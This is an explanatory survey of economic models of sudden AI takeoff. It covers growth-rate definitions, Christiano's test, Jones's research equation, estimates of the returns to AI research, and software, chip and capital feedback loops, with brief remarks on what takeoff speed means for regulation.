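# Economic models of sudden AI takeoff, and insurance, funding and regulation as responses

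## What a sudden AI takeoff means in economic terms

An AI takeoff is the transition from economically important AI to AI far more capable than people, together with the effects of that transition on economic growth. Computer scientists began debating how long it would take in the 1960s, and over the past decade economists have joined the debate, using models they had built to explain why incomes rise. In those models, growth comes from research. AI may come to do that research, including research on better AI, in which case the models can behave very differently.

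A sudden takeoff can be measured against how steadily a rich economy has grown so far. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares average income per person in the United States since 1870 with a line rising 2% a year. The line fits well over the whole period, despite a dip and rebound around the Depression and the Second World War. At 2% a year, income doubles about every 35 years. Matt Clancy, an economist quoted in AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, calculates that ten years of growth at 20% would equal about 90 years of progress at the old pace, enough to go from covered wagons to rockets.

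### Speed and discontinuity

A takeoff can seem sudden because growth picks up quickly or because progress jumps. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, defines a discontinuity as a very large and abrupt gain, well above what the earlier trend would have suggested. It treats how fast the economy grows afterwards as a separate question. Two hypothetical paths for output, both starting at 100, show the difference.

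| Year | Smooth path: growth | Smooth path: output | Jump path: growth | Jump path: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 24% | 152 | 200% | 328 |
| 5 | 48% | 224 | 3% | 338 |
| 6 | 96% | 440 | 3% | 348 |

On the smooth path, the growth rate doubles every year, and output more than quadruples by year 6. Anyone who had noticed the pattern by year 3 could have predicted this. On the jump path, output triples in year 4 without warning, and then the economy goes back to growing at 3%. By year 6, output is higher on the smooth path. A takeoff is discontinuous if it contains a jump like the one in year 4, however fast the economy grows before or after it.

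Well-known writers on the subject combine these views differently. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both a jump and runaway self-improvement, while Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, expects the self-improvement without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but he still expects the world economy to double every few weeks or months.

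### Exponential growth, explosive growth and singularities

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same, which is 35 years at 2% annual growth and a little under four years at 20%. Steady growth of 20% a year would be extraordinarily fast but still exponential. Growth is explosive when the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also requires that the rate eventually pass every fixed level, so a growth rate that rose from 2% and levelled off near 5% would not qualify.

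Explosive growth ends in a singularity, meaning that the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, only if the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes 35 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the sum 35 + 17.5 + 8.75 and so on never exceeds 70 years. Infinitely many doublings then fit in before year 70, so the model has a singularity at that date. If instead the second doubling takes a half of 35 years, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, the times still shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2020) call explosive growth without a singularity a Type I growth explosion and explosive growth with one a Type II.

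Much of the literature conflates faster-than-exponential growth with a singularity, which Ord attributes to a choice of formula. Economists usually assume that a technology improves at a rate proportional to some power of its current level. If that power is above one, the formula always produces a singularity. Other equally simple formulas produce growth faster than any exponential without a singularity.

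Basic physics rules out the infinity in such a model, as Trammell and Korinek point out, but growth could resemble the curve for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. The date of the singularity is best read as a date by which the model will have stopped applying. The curve could still fit well over a very wide range of capability before then.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

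*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a test based only on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Even this "slow" four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year, far beyond anything on record for the world as a whole. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days.

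The smooth path in the table passes Christiano's test because output doubles between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, and doesn't double within a single year until year 7. The jump path fails. Some paths without a jump also fail, such as one on which growth rises tenfold at each step, from 3% to 30% to 300%. A path can also pass the test and still lead to a singularity. For example, a path on which output doubles in eight years, then four, two and one passes, and if the doubling times keep halving, the singularity arrives one year later.

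AI Impacts used rough estimates of world output, reaching far back into prehistory, to check how often growth has failed the test. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. A probable second case coincides with the beginnings of agriculture, for which records are thin. AI Impacts did not count the Industrial Revolution as a case.

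Christiano expects AI to pass too. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect, so the world should already have changed a great deal by the time human-level AI arrives. He grants that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception.

The test is weak because it measures output, which can lag behind the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold every year while the rest stays at 100, total output runs roughly 100, 101, 110, 200, 1,100. Although the AI part grows steadily, the national accounts would show growth of about 1% in the first year and 9% in the second, followed by a tenfold increase over the next two years. The path fails Christiano's test. Tenfold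 annual growth is an extreme assumption, but something similar happens with any small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy.

### Where growth comes from

Predicting when growth would accelerate requires a model of what produces it. Economists use an ideas production function, an equation that links the rate of new discovery to research effort and the stock of existing knowledge. The economist Charles Jones gave it its now standard form in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). The number of scientists and engineers in American research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but growth had not picked up. This contradicted earlier models, in which having more researchers made an economy grow permanently faster.

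Jones's equation, in the notation that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses, with a constant δ for the productivity of research, is

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort. (Jones's papers alternate between β and another symbol, φ, which equals 1 − β. The equation is the same.)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because some of them pursue the same results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can produce. If it is 3, each doubling cuts that rate to an eighth.

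This explains the puzzle of the 2% line, because growth stays level only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, that is, if research effort expands just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. The clearest case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. From such data, Jones derives a β of about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole, taking λ as 1. To keep technology improving by 1% a year, research effort would therefore have to grow by 0.2% a year for chips and by 3% for the whole economy.

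In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, and much of the dispute about takeoff is over its value for AI research. As long as only people do research, their number limits growth, and in Jones's model the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows. By Jones's accounting, population growth has supplied only about a fifth of American growth since 1950, and the rest has come from more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research. Those gains cannot continue forever, so on this view growth could well slow down. If machines did research, the supply of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people.

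The size of the effect depends on how well machines can replace the other inputs to research and production. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Trammell and Korinek give the example of bicycle frames and wheels, whose elasticity is zero. A workshop with 100 frames and 200 wheels can make 100 bicycles, and it can still make only 100 if wheels become a thousand times more plentiful. Most pairs of inputs are more flexible, but whenever the elasticity is below one, adding more of one input helps less and less, and the scarce input limits output.

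### From Good to the growth economists

The idea that AI could improve itself long predates the use of these equations in the debate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He was in favour of this, and opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

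Good's argument that each machine can design a better one does not show that improvements come faster and faster, because it leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the last, which Jones represents with β. If the difficulty rises enough at each step, progress continues but slows down.

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, supplied equations two decades later. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), artificial researchers make computing costs fall faster, so society can afford more artificial researchers, and their number reaches infinity within years. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he identified continued exponential decline in computing costs as the doubtful assumption.

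In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip, and ask under what conditions it could produce a singularity. Their main reason for doubt is that tasks may be poor substitutes for one another, which economists call a low elasticity of substitution. Output then depends on the "weak links", the essential tasks that nobody has yet automated, and so does the production of ideas. In this framework, whether Good's prediction holds depends on the size of a few parameters.

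### Why speed matters for policy

Governments mostly learn about a technology by watching what it does. Solomonoff observed that new technologies used to spread slowly enough for people to understand them and adjust, but that people had not managed nuclear energy well even with decades to think about it. A fast takeoff shortens the time available to learn. A discontinuous one may remove the most useful part of that time, because, as Ord argues, larger jumps in capability between releases take away the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Courts and insurers also rely on past losses, so they would have less of this evidence too.

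In any case, growth statistics may give poor warning of AI's dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, since breaking one link can do great damage. An AI superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system while most of the economy still had other tasks left to automate.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. They want governments to track several indicators in real time, with systems that can detect a discontinuity as well as project a trend, and to decide in advance which events would force a change of plan. One of their examples is AI automating more than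 half of AI research.

Suppose a safety rule takes three years to write and pass. On the smooth path in the table, a legislature might begin work at the end of year 3, when growth has reached an alarming 12% and output is 122. By the time the rule takes effect, output is 440 and the systems the drafters had in mind are long out of date. On the jump path, the legislature has no reason to begin until output has tripled, so only rules it passed beforehand can help.

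## When AI research speeds up AI research: the single feedback loop

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion has one feedback loop. AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and better software lets the same computers do more research. Software here means everything about an AI system except the chips, including its design, its training methods and data, and the prompts and tools that people add afterwards. The model changes only the term for research effort in Jones's equation for the growth of technology.

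### The threshold

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of research work that AI can do with one unit of computing power, or compute. Jones's equation for its growth is

growth rate of S = δ × R^λ ÷ S^β

While people do the research, the effort R depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it, R equals the compute available for research, C, multiplied by the work that each unit of compute can do, which is S. Putting C × S in place of R gives

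growth rate of S = δ × C^λ × S^(λ − β)

A growth rate is the rate of change of S divided by S, so multiplying both sides by S gives

rate of change of S = δ × C^λ × S^(1 + λ − β)

Suppose C stays fixed. Doubling S doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also when the exponent 1 + λ − β and the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above one. If r is below one, growth slows down, and if r is exactly one, growth is exponential. Ord derives the same condition but uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is a different number from λ/β but passes one at the same point.

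This example holds compute fixed, sets λ to 1 and assumes the first doubling of S takes four months. If β is 0.8, then r is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to about 31 months, so the model reaches a singularity after that time. If β is 1.25, then r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

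| β | r | Months to a 32-fold gain in S | Months to a 1,000-fold gain | Months to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 15 | 23 | 29 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 29 | 98 | 655 |

The cases look fairly similar at first. A 32-fold gain takes only about twice as long in the bottom row as in the top one, and an observer in the first year would struggle to tell which case applied. A million-fold gain takes a little over two years in the top row and more than half a century in the bottom one.

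Knowing r is enough to tell whether growth accelerates, but not when the singularity would arrive, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the gap between λ and β. Halving both, to 0.5 and 0.4, leaves r at 1.25, but each doubling then takes about 93% as long as the last, and the singularity moves from 31 months to about 60.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point to human population as a past case of r above one. More people could farm more land, and they came up with better ways of farming it. The population was 200 million in the year 0 and took about 1,100 years to double. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

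The S in this model measures how much work AI gets out of a chip, so a rise in S amounts to more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls this a labour explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter. It is unclear how much that would add. Ho and Whitfill (2025) note in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little, and that nobody has good data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers.

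### Full automation without an explosion

AI does all the research in every row of the table, but growth explodes only in the top row. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accordingly reject Good's conclusion that an explosion must follow once machines can design better machines. They distinguish AI's ability to do research as well as people, at the same cost, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Research can be fully automated without this acceleration. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a singularity.

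Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Progress consists of writing papers, and a single AI researcher writes one a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1, and the total time converges on 8 months as the doublings continue. Research gets harder in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress accelerates as long as the number of papers needed less than doubles.

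Even without an explosion, automation could bring a burst of very fast progress. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough compute to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and guess that so many extra researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the doubling time fell to one month and r were 0.7, the first doubling would take a month and the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software efficiency would rise about 30-fold in under a year, before progress slowed much further. They very roughly equate this to a year of AI progress at the time they wrote from all sources, including more and better chips. The burst would come when AI could already replace its own developers.

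The size of this burst depends on how efficient the first automated researchers are. If they needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated. If human research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson apply this method to computer algorithms of all kinds. For large problems, the efficiency of the median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year over several decades. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. Eth and Davidson warn against putting much weight on this figure.

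Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend simple division only for rough estimates and compare it with more careful methods. The careful methods fit Jones's equation to historical data. Because the equation has three unknowns (λ, β and δ), this takes at least four measurements of the technology's level, and more once the statistician allows for random variation. In AI there is often just one number, an average rate of improvement. The best available approach is then Bayesian, which means starting from a plausible range for each unknown and narrowing it with whatever data exist. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates from the research:

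| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. Its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. If λ is 1, a value of 0.8 means each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and a value of 2.4 means it takes a third less time.

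Chess has unusually good data, because programmers have updated the open-source engine Stockfish frequently since 2013, and researchers can measure how much less compute each new version needs to play equally well. Even with this data, Erdil and colleagues show that the estimate depends on how the statistical model treats jumps in efficiency, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish's developers introduced neural networks.

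Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise in 2025 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates are above one in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges are wide and overlap.

### Hidden research and growing compute

These estimates are only as accurate as their measure of research effort, and progress in a field often comes from people outside it. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and owe a lot to work on image recognition. A count of papers on language leaves out that work. For chess, one could count only the people who build the best engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group can grow much faster because it starts smaller, and faster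 growth in effort gives a lower estimate of r for the same progress.

The error could therefore go either way. Ho and Whitfill think that a measure covering universities as well as AI companies would probably show slower growth in effort, which would raise r. More fundamentally, Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort explained past progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. Research surely does have an effect, but the data are too weak to settle whether r is 0.8, in which case the feedback loop fades, or 1.25, in which case it explodes.

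Compute is a separate problem, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and the compute for those experiments has grown along with the number of researchers. If much of the past progress came from the experiments, then counting only researchers overstates how much people contributed, and adding millions of AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than past progress would imply.

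Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI depends heavily on whether compute is counted as a research input. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If only staff is counted, r is about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill instead give compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, which lowers r to just under 1. Compute was growing quickly in this period, and they calculate that if it were fixed, the effective value of each of their estimates would drop to a third of its size, well below the threshold.

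The newest estimate, by Cunningham and colleagues, is similar. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With effort still tripling, r would be between about 0.8 and 2.1. Effort may have started growing faster, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own AI coding tools had risen 100-fold in six months. If so, r is lower than calculated unless algorithmic progress sped up to match.

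### How quick and how large

Eth and Davidson base their own estimate of r on the 1.4 for image recognition, which covers only the efficiency of training. Techniques applied after training and methods for producing answers faster multiply the gains from training, and could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is about 1 to 4 under the conditions of the time, when compute was growing. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if the chips stay fixed.

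The adjustments are judgement calls, and the two upward ones account for most of the difference between their optimism about r and Ho and Whitfill's figures. The upward adjustments have a real basis, since new abilities have contributed more to AI's usefulness than lower costs have. But converting an ability into an equivalent number of efficiency doublings is guesswork.

A separate 2025 estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden also accounts for new abilities and limited compute. Davidson and colleagues give its central value as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is again 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the doubling times add up to about nine months at 1.2 and about two and a half months at 3.6. At 0.4, the third doubling alone takes eight months, and the explosion never happens. The same evidence is therefore compatible with a transformation within three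 months and with about a year of fast progress that then slows down.

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop accelerates on its own at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They give higher odds once AI also designs and builds chips. Estimates of r fall both above and below one, so roughly even odds are reasonable if the equation is taken at face value, though Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute would lower those odds.

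The size of an explosion depends on how long r stays above one. It must eventually fall, because there is a limit to how much research can improve what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. Humans were just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and their abilities vary widely. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that AI could learn much more efficiently.

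All of these calculations apply Jones's equation far outside the conditions in which economists tested it. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas in a software explosion the workforce could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. As Ho and Whitfill point out, the equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so a big enough workforce would produce unlimited progress almost immediately. In practice, human and AI researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

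## Loops through chips, investment and the wider economy

The software loop runs on a fixed set of chips. If AI can do paid work in the rest of the economy, its earnings can buy more chips, and AI can help design better ones. These routes are slower than rewriting software, but together they could produce explosive growth even if the software loop alone would fade.

### Machines that make machines

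Every economy already has a loop of this kind, in which some output is invested in capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and capital adds to output. Suppose better technology lets the same workers and capital produce 1% more. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, its capital eventually grows by 1% too. Capital earns roughly a third of income, so under standard assumptions 1% more capital adds about a third of 1% to output. Investing part of that extra output adds another ninth of 1%, and so on, until the total gain, including the original 1%, reaches about 1.5%. In general, the loop multiplies a gain from technology by 1/(1 − α), where α (alpha) is capital's share of income.

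Automation raises α, which reflects the share of tasks that machines do in a simple model that Aghion and colleagues take from the economist Joseph Zeira. Automating half of all tasks gives a multiplier of 2, and automating nine-tenths gives 10. Aghion and colleagues point out that this model is incomplete, because it implies that growth and capital's share of income should have risen throughout two centuries of automation. Both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

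Once machines can do every task in production, α is 1 and the rounds of investment no longer shrink. Output is then A × K, where K is the number of machines and A, in Trammell and Korinek's interpretation, is how many machines a machine can build in a year. The growth rate of output is

g + s × A − d

where g is the rate at which technology improves A, s is the share of output that the economy invests, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year.

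An economy that invests 25% of its output, loses 5% of its machines a year and has an A of 0.4 grows by 5% a year indefinitely without technical progress, just by accumulating machines. If A also improves by 2% a year, growth starts at 7%, reaches 17% after 35 years, when A has doubled, and reaches 37% after 70. This is explosive growth without a singularity, and it doesn't require automating research. The size of the initial jump depends mainly on how quickly machines can reproduce. If a machine could build its own replacement in a year, making A equal to 1, the same economy would start at 22% instead of 7%.

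People this rich might save less, but the return on savings would rise along with A. Trammell and Korinek show that saving could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

Land and other natural resources are a more serious limit, since machines cannot make more of them. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which resources always earn 5% of income. Full automation of production then raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, and the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 20. If the economy had been growing by 2% a year, growth would settle at about 27% a year. This is exponential rather than explosive growth, but output would double in under three years.

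They consider 5% a cautious estimate of the share of income that goes to land and energy, because the share is lower today and isn't noticeably rising. Humanity also uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. But the calculation assumes that the share stays constant as output grows. If nothing can replace land or energy, their share eventually rises and growth slows.

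The loop can start while consumer goods still require labour. If machines can make more machines without people, their number can grow rapidly. With a capital share of one-third in consumer goods, a stock of machines growing by 30% a year would raise consumption by 10% a year. This requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour of at least one in making those goods.

Full automation does not necessarily depend on a breakthrough in AI either. Suppose a robot that could do any job cost 20 times as much to run as a worker earns. If wages grew by 2% a year, the robot would become worth using after about 150 years, even if it never got cheaper. Progress in AI matters for a sudden takeoff because it could shorten this wait to a few years.

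### Automating research before production

AI may well automate research before it can do most physical work. If production still depends on labour, output and the stock of machines grow in step with technology. A 1% gain in technology then provides 1% more machines for research, which raise technology by a further r%. As in the software loop, growth explodes if r is above one. But r now describes research across the whole economy. Using estimates from Bloom and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek put it at about a third. Growth would then eventually fade if the population stayed constant. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating all research would raise technology's long-run growth rate from 0.33% to only 0.5% a year.

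Growth could still be very fast for a while. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about a million billion computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. So much research could also lead to machines that do the remaining work, in which case the capital loop would sustain the acceleration.

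However, companies might not want to pay for all this research. An innovation earns profits only until a competitor improves on it, so if innovations arrive faster, each earns profits for a shorter time. In some growth models this is enough to prevent an explosion, even though machines could do the research.

The threshold is lower if machines can partly replace labour in production, because the investment multiplier then amplifies each gain in technology. Let fA be the share of research tasks that machines do, and assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. Adding 1% more machines raises research effort by fA% and technology by r × fA%. After the rounds of investment, output and the number of machines are r × fA ÷ (1 − α)% higher. If this is more than 1%, each addition to the stock of machines leads to a larger one, and growth explodes.

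If labour earns 60% of income and machines do all the research, r has to be above 0.6, so an r of one-third falls well short. But Trammell and Korinek also cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession expanded. A company using AI could avoid this decline by running more copies of its best system. Excluding the decline, Ekerdt and Wu put r at about 0.6, which is at the threshold.

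Partial automation of research can also be enough for explosive growth. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in both production and research. If r is 2, a 1% increase in machines leads to a further 2% increase, and the model has a singularity. If r is a third, the further increase is a third of 1%, and growth does not explode.

### Adding software and chips

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the research that improves AI. In its general model, an advance in one research sector can make research in others more productive. For example, better software gives chip designers more AI workers, and the chips they design can then run more AI software researchers. Higher output also funds more research in every sector.

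They calibrate a version with software research, chip research, research on all other technology, and the production of goods and services. The number of AI workers depends on how much the economy spends on chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how efficiently the software uses it. A 1% gain in any of these raises the number of AI workers by 1%.

Suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1%. If AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research, research effort there rises by fS%, and software efficiency rises by rS × fS%. In the same way, chip efficiency rises by rH × fH%. In production, where AI does a share fY of the work, extra output pays for more chips. The direct gain in output is (1 − α) × fY%, because 1 − α is labour's share of income, and the investment multiplier of 1/(1 − α) turns this back into fY%. Other research contributes rA × fA ÷ (1 − α)%, as before. Growth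 is explosive if these contributions add up to more than the original 1%:

fY + rS × fS + rH × fH + rA × fA ÷ (1 − α) > 1

Davidson and colleagues set labour's share at 0.6, rS at about 1, rH at 5 and rA at 0.32. Their values for chips (rH) and other technology (rA) are close to those that follow from Jones's β figures of 0.2 and about 3, respectively.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Production | Software research | Chip research | Other research | Sum |
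|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% in every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 20% of chip research, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

The first two cases are at the threshold, so slightly more automation would make growth explosive. The third is well past it. With rS at 1, software research on its own would be exactly at the threshold, and the 5% automation elsewhere pushes growth past it. With that 5%, the third case is explosive for any rS above about 0.67. Most, but not all, of the range that Eth and Davidson give for a fixed set of chips, 0.5 to 2, is above this value.

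Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the sum in the first case. Automating a given share of it does five times as much for explosive growth as automating the same share of production. (In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues say about ten times, which doesn't fit the values above.)

The low threshold therefore depends heavily on rH being 5. Trammell and Korinek warn that this value assumes the chip industry gained nothing from research in other industries. If it gained much, rH is lower. AI would have to do about 20% of tasks in every sector with rH at 2.5, and about 28% with rH at 1, both still far below full automation.

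High returns in chip research also help explain why Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider acceleration more likely once AI designs and builds chips as well. The extra loops take longer to work, though, because a new chip design needs a factory to make it and customers who can afford it, while a new algorithm can spread across existing computers right away.

Automation can have large effects below the threshold too. If the sum is 0.5, a 1% increase in AI workers leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the sum is 0.9, the total is 10%. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13% would bring the economy to the threshold for explosive growth. The approach to the threshold could be hard to notice, because most of the change in growth comes from the last few percentage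 points.

### How soon the simulated economies explode

A sum above one does not mean that an explosion is near. If the sum is only just above one, Davidson and colleagues note, output may take many decades to diverge. They therefore simulate several cases, with the model calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. Automating all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity in about six years. Automating 15% of tasks in every sector takes about 16 years, and 20% takes about nine. (The body of the paper has these last two dates the other way round, but a note to the figure gives them in this order, which is the only one that makes sense, since more automation should bring the date forward.)

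The software case comes first even though its sum of 1.33 is lower than the 1.51 for 20% automation everywhere, probably because software can improve quickly without waiting for the economy to build anything. The condition measures how much each round of the loops adds, but the date also depends on how long a round takes.

A "singularity" in these simulations is the point at which growth passes 200% a year, enough to triple output in a year. That would be extraordinary, but far short of infinite output. The simulations begin with AI taking over a given share of tasks at once, and that share then stays fixed. The six years therefore start when AI already does all software research. They don't include the time it takes to reach that point or any further automation after that, which would speed up growth.

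The simulated economies also invest a large share of their output, at implied rates of 41% and 25%. Households and governments would have to accept this while growth was still building up. The returns to research come from historical estimates, some of them old and from fields other than AI, and rH may not stay at 5 when AI designs the chips.

The baseline also assumes that AI and human work substitute for each other well enough that the tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck for the rest. This assumption is the main reason the threshold can be as low as 13%. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is possible even with bottlenecks, but only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

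### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, has such bottlenecks built in. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and the remaining computing power runs the digital workers that do them. Part of their output pays for the next round of investment. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that only people can do hold back output. Chips also cost more if they are built quickly.

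Growth in the model accelerates long before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%. They then add three assumptions that slow growth: companies capture only part of the benefit from their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

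The model's near-term figures are much less credible. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They compare this with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Adding the constraints that slow companies and investors lowers the share to about 15%, still far above any level seen so far.

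These sums are so large because an imaginary planner chooses them to maximise people's consumption over time and, in the default version of the model, knows in advance what AI will be able to do. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating all work even slightly sooner would justify an enormous investment. Real companies compete with each other, keep only part of the gains and may expect future regulation or taxes. Potlogea and Ho cannot say which of the possible reasons matters most in explaining why actual investment is lower than the planner's. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, before counting AI's possible harms, but accept that investors may see something important that the model leaves out.

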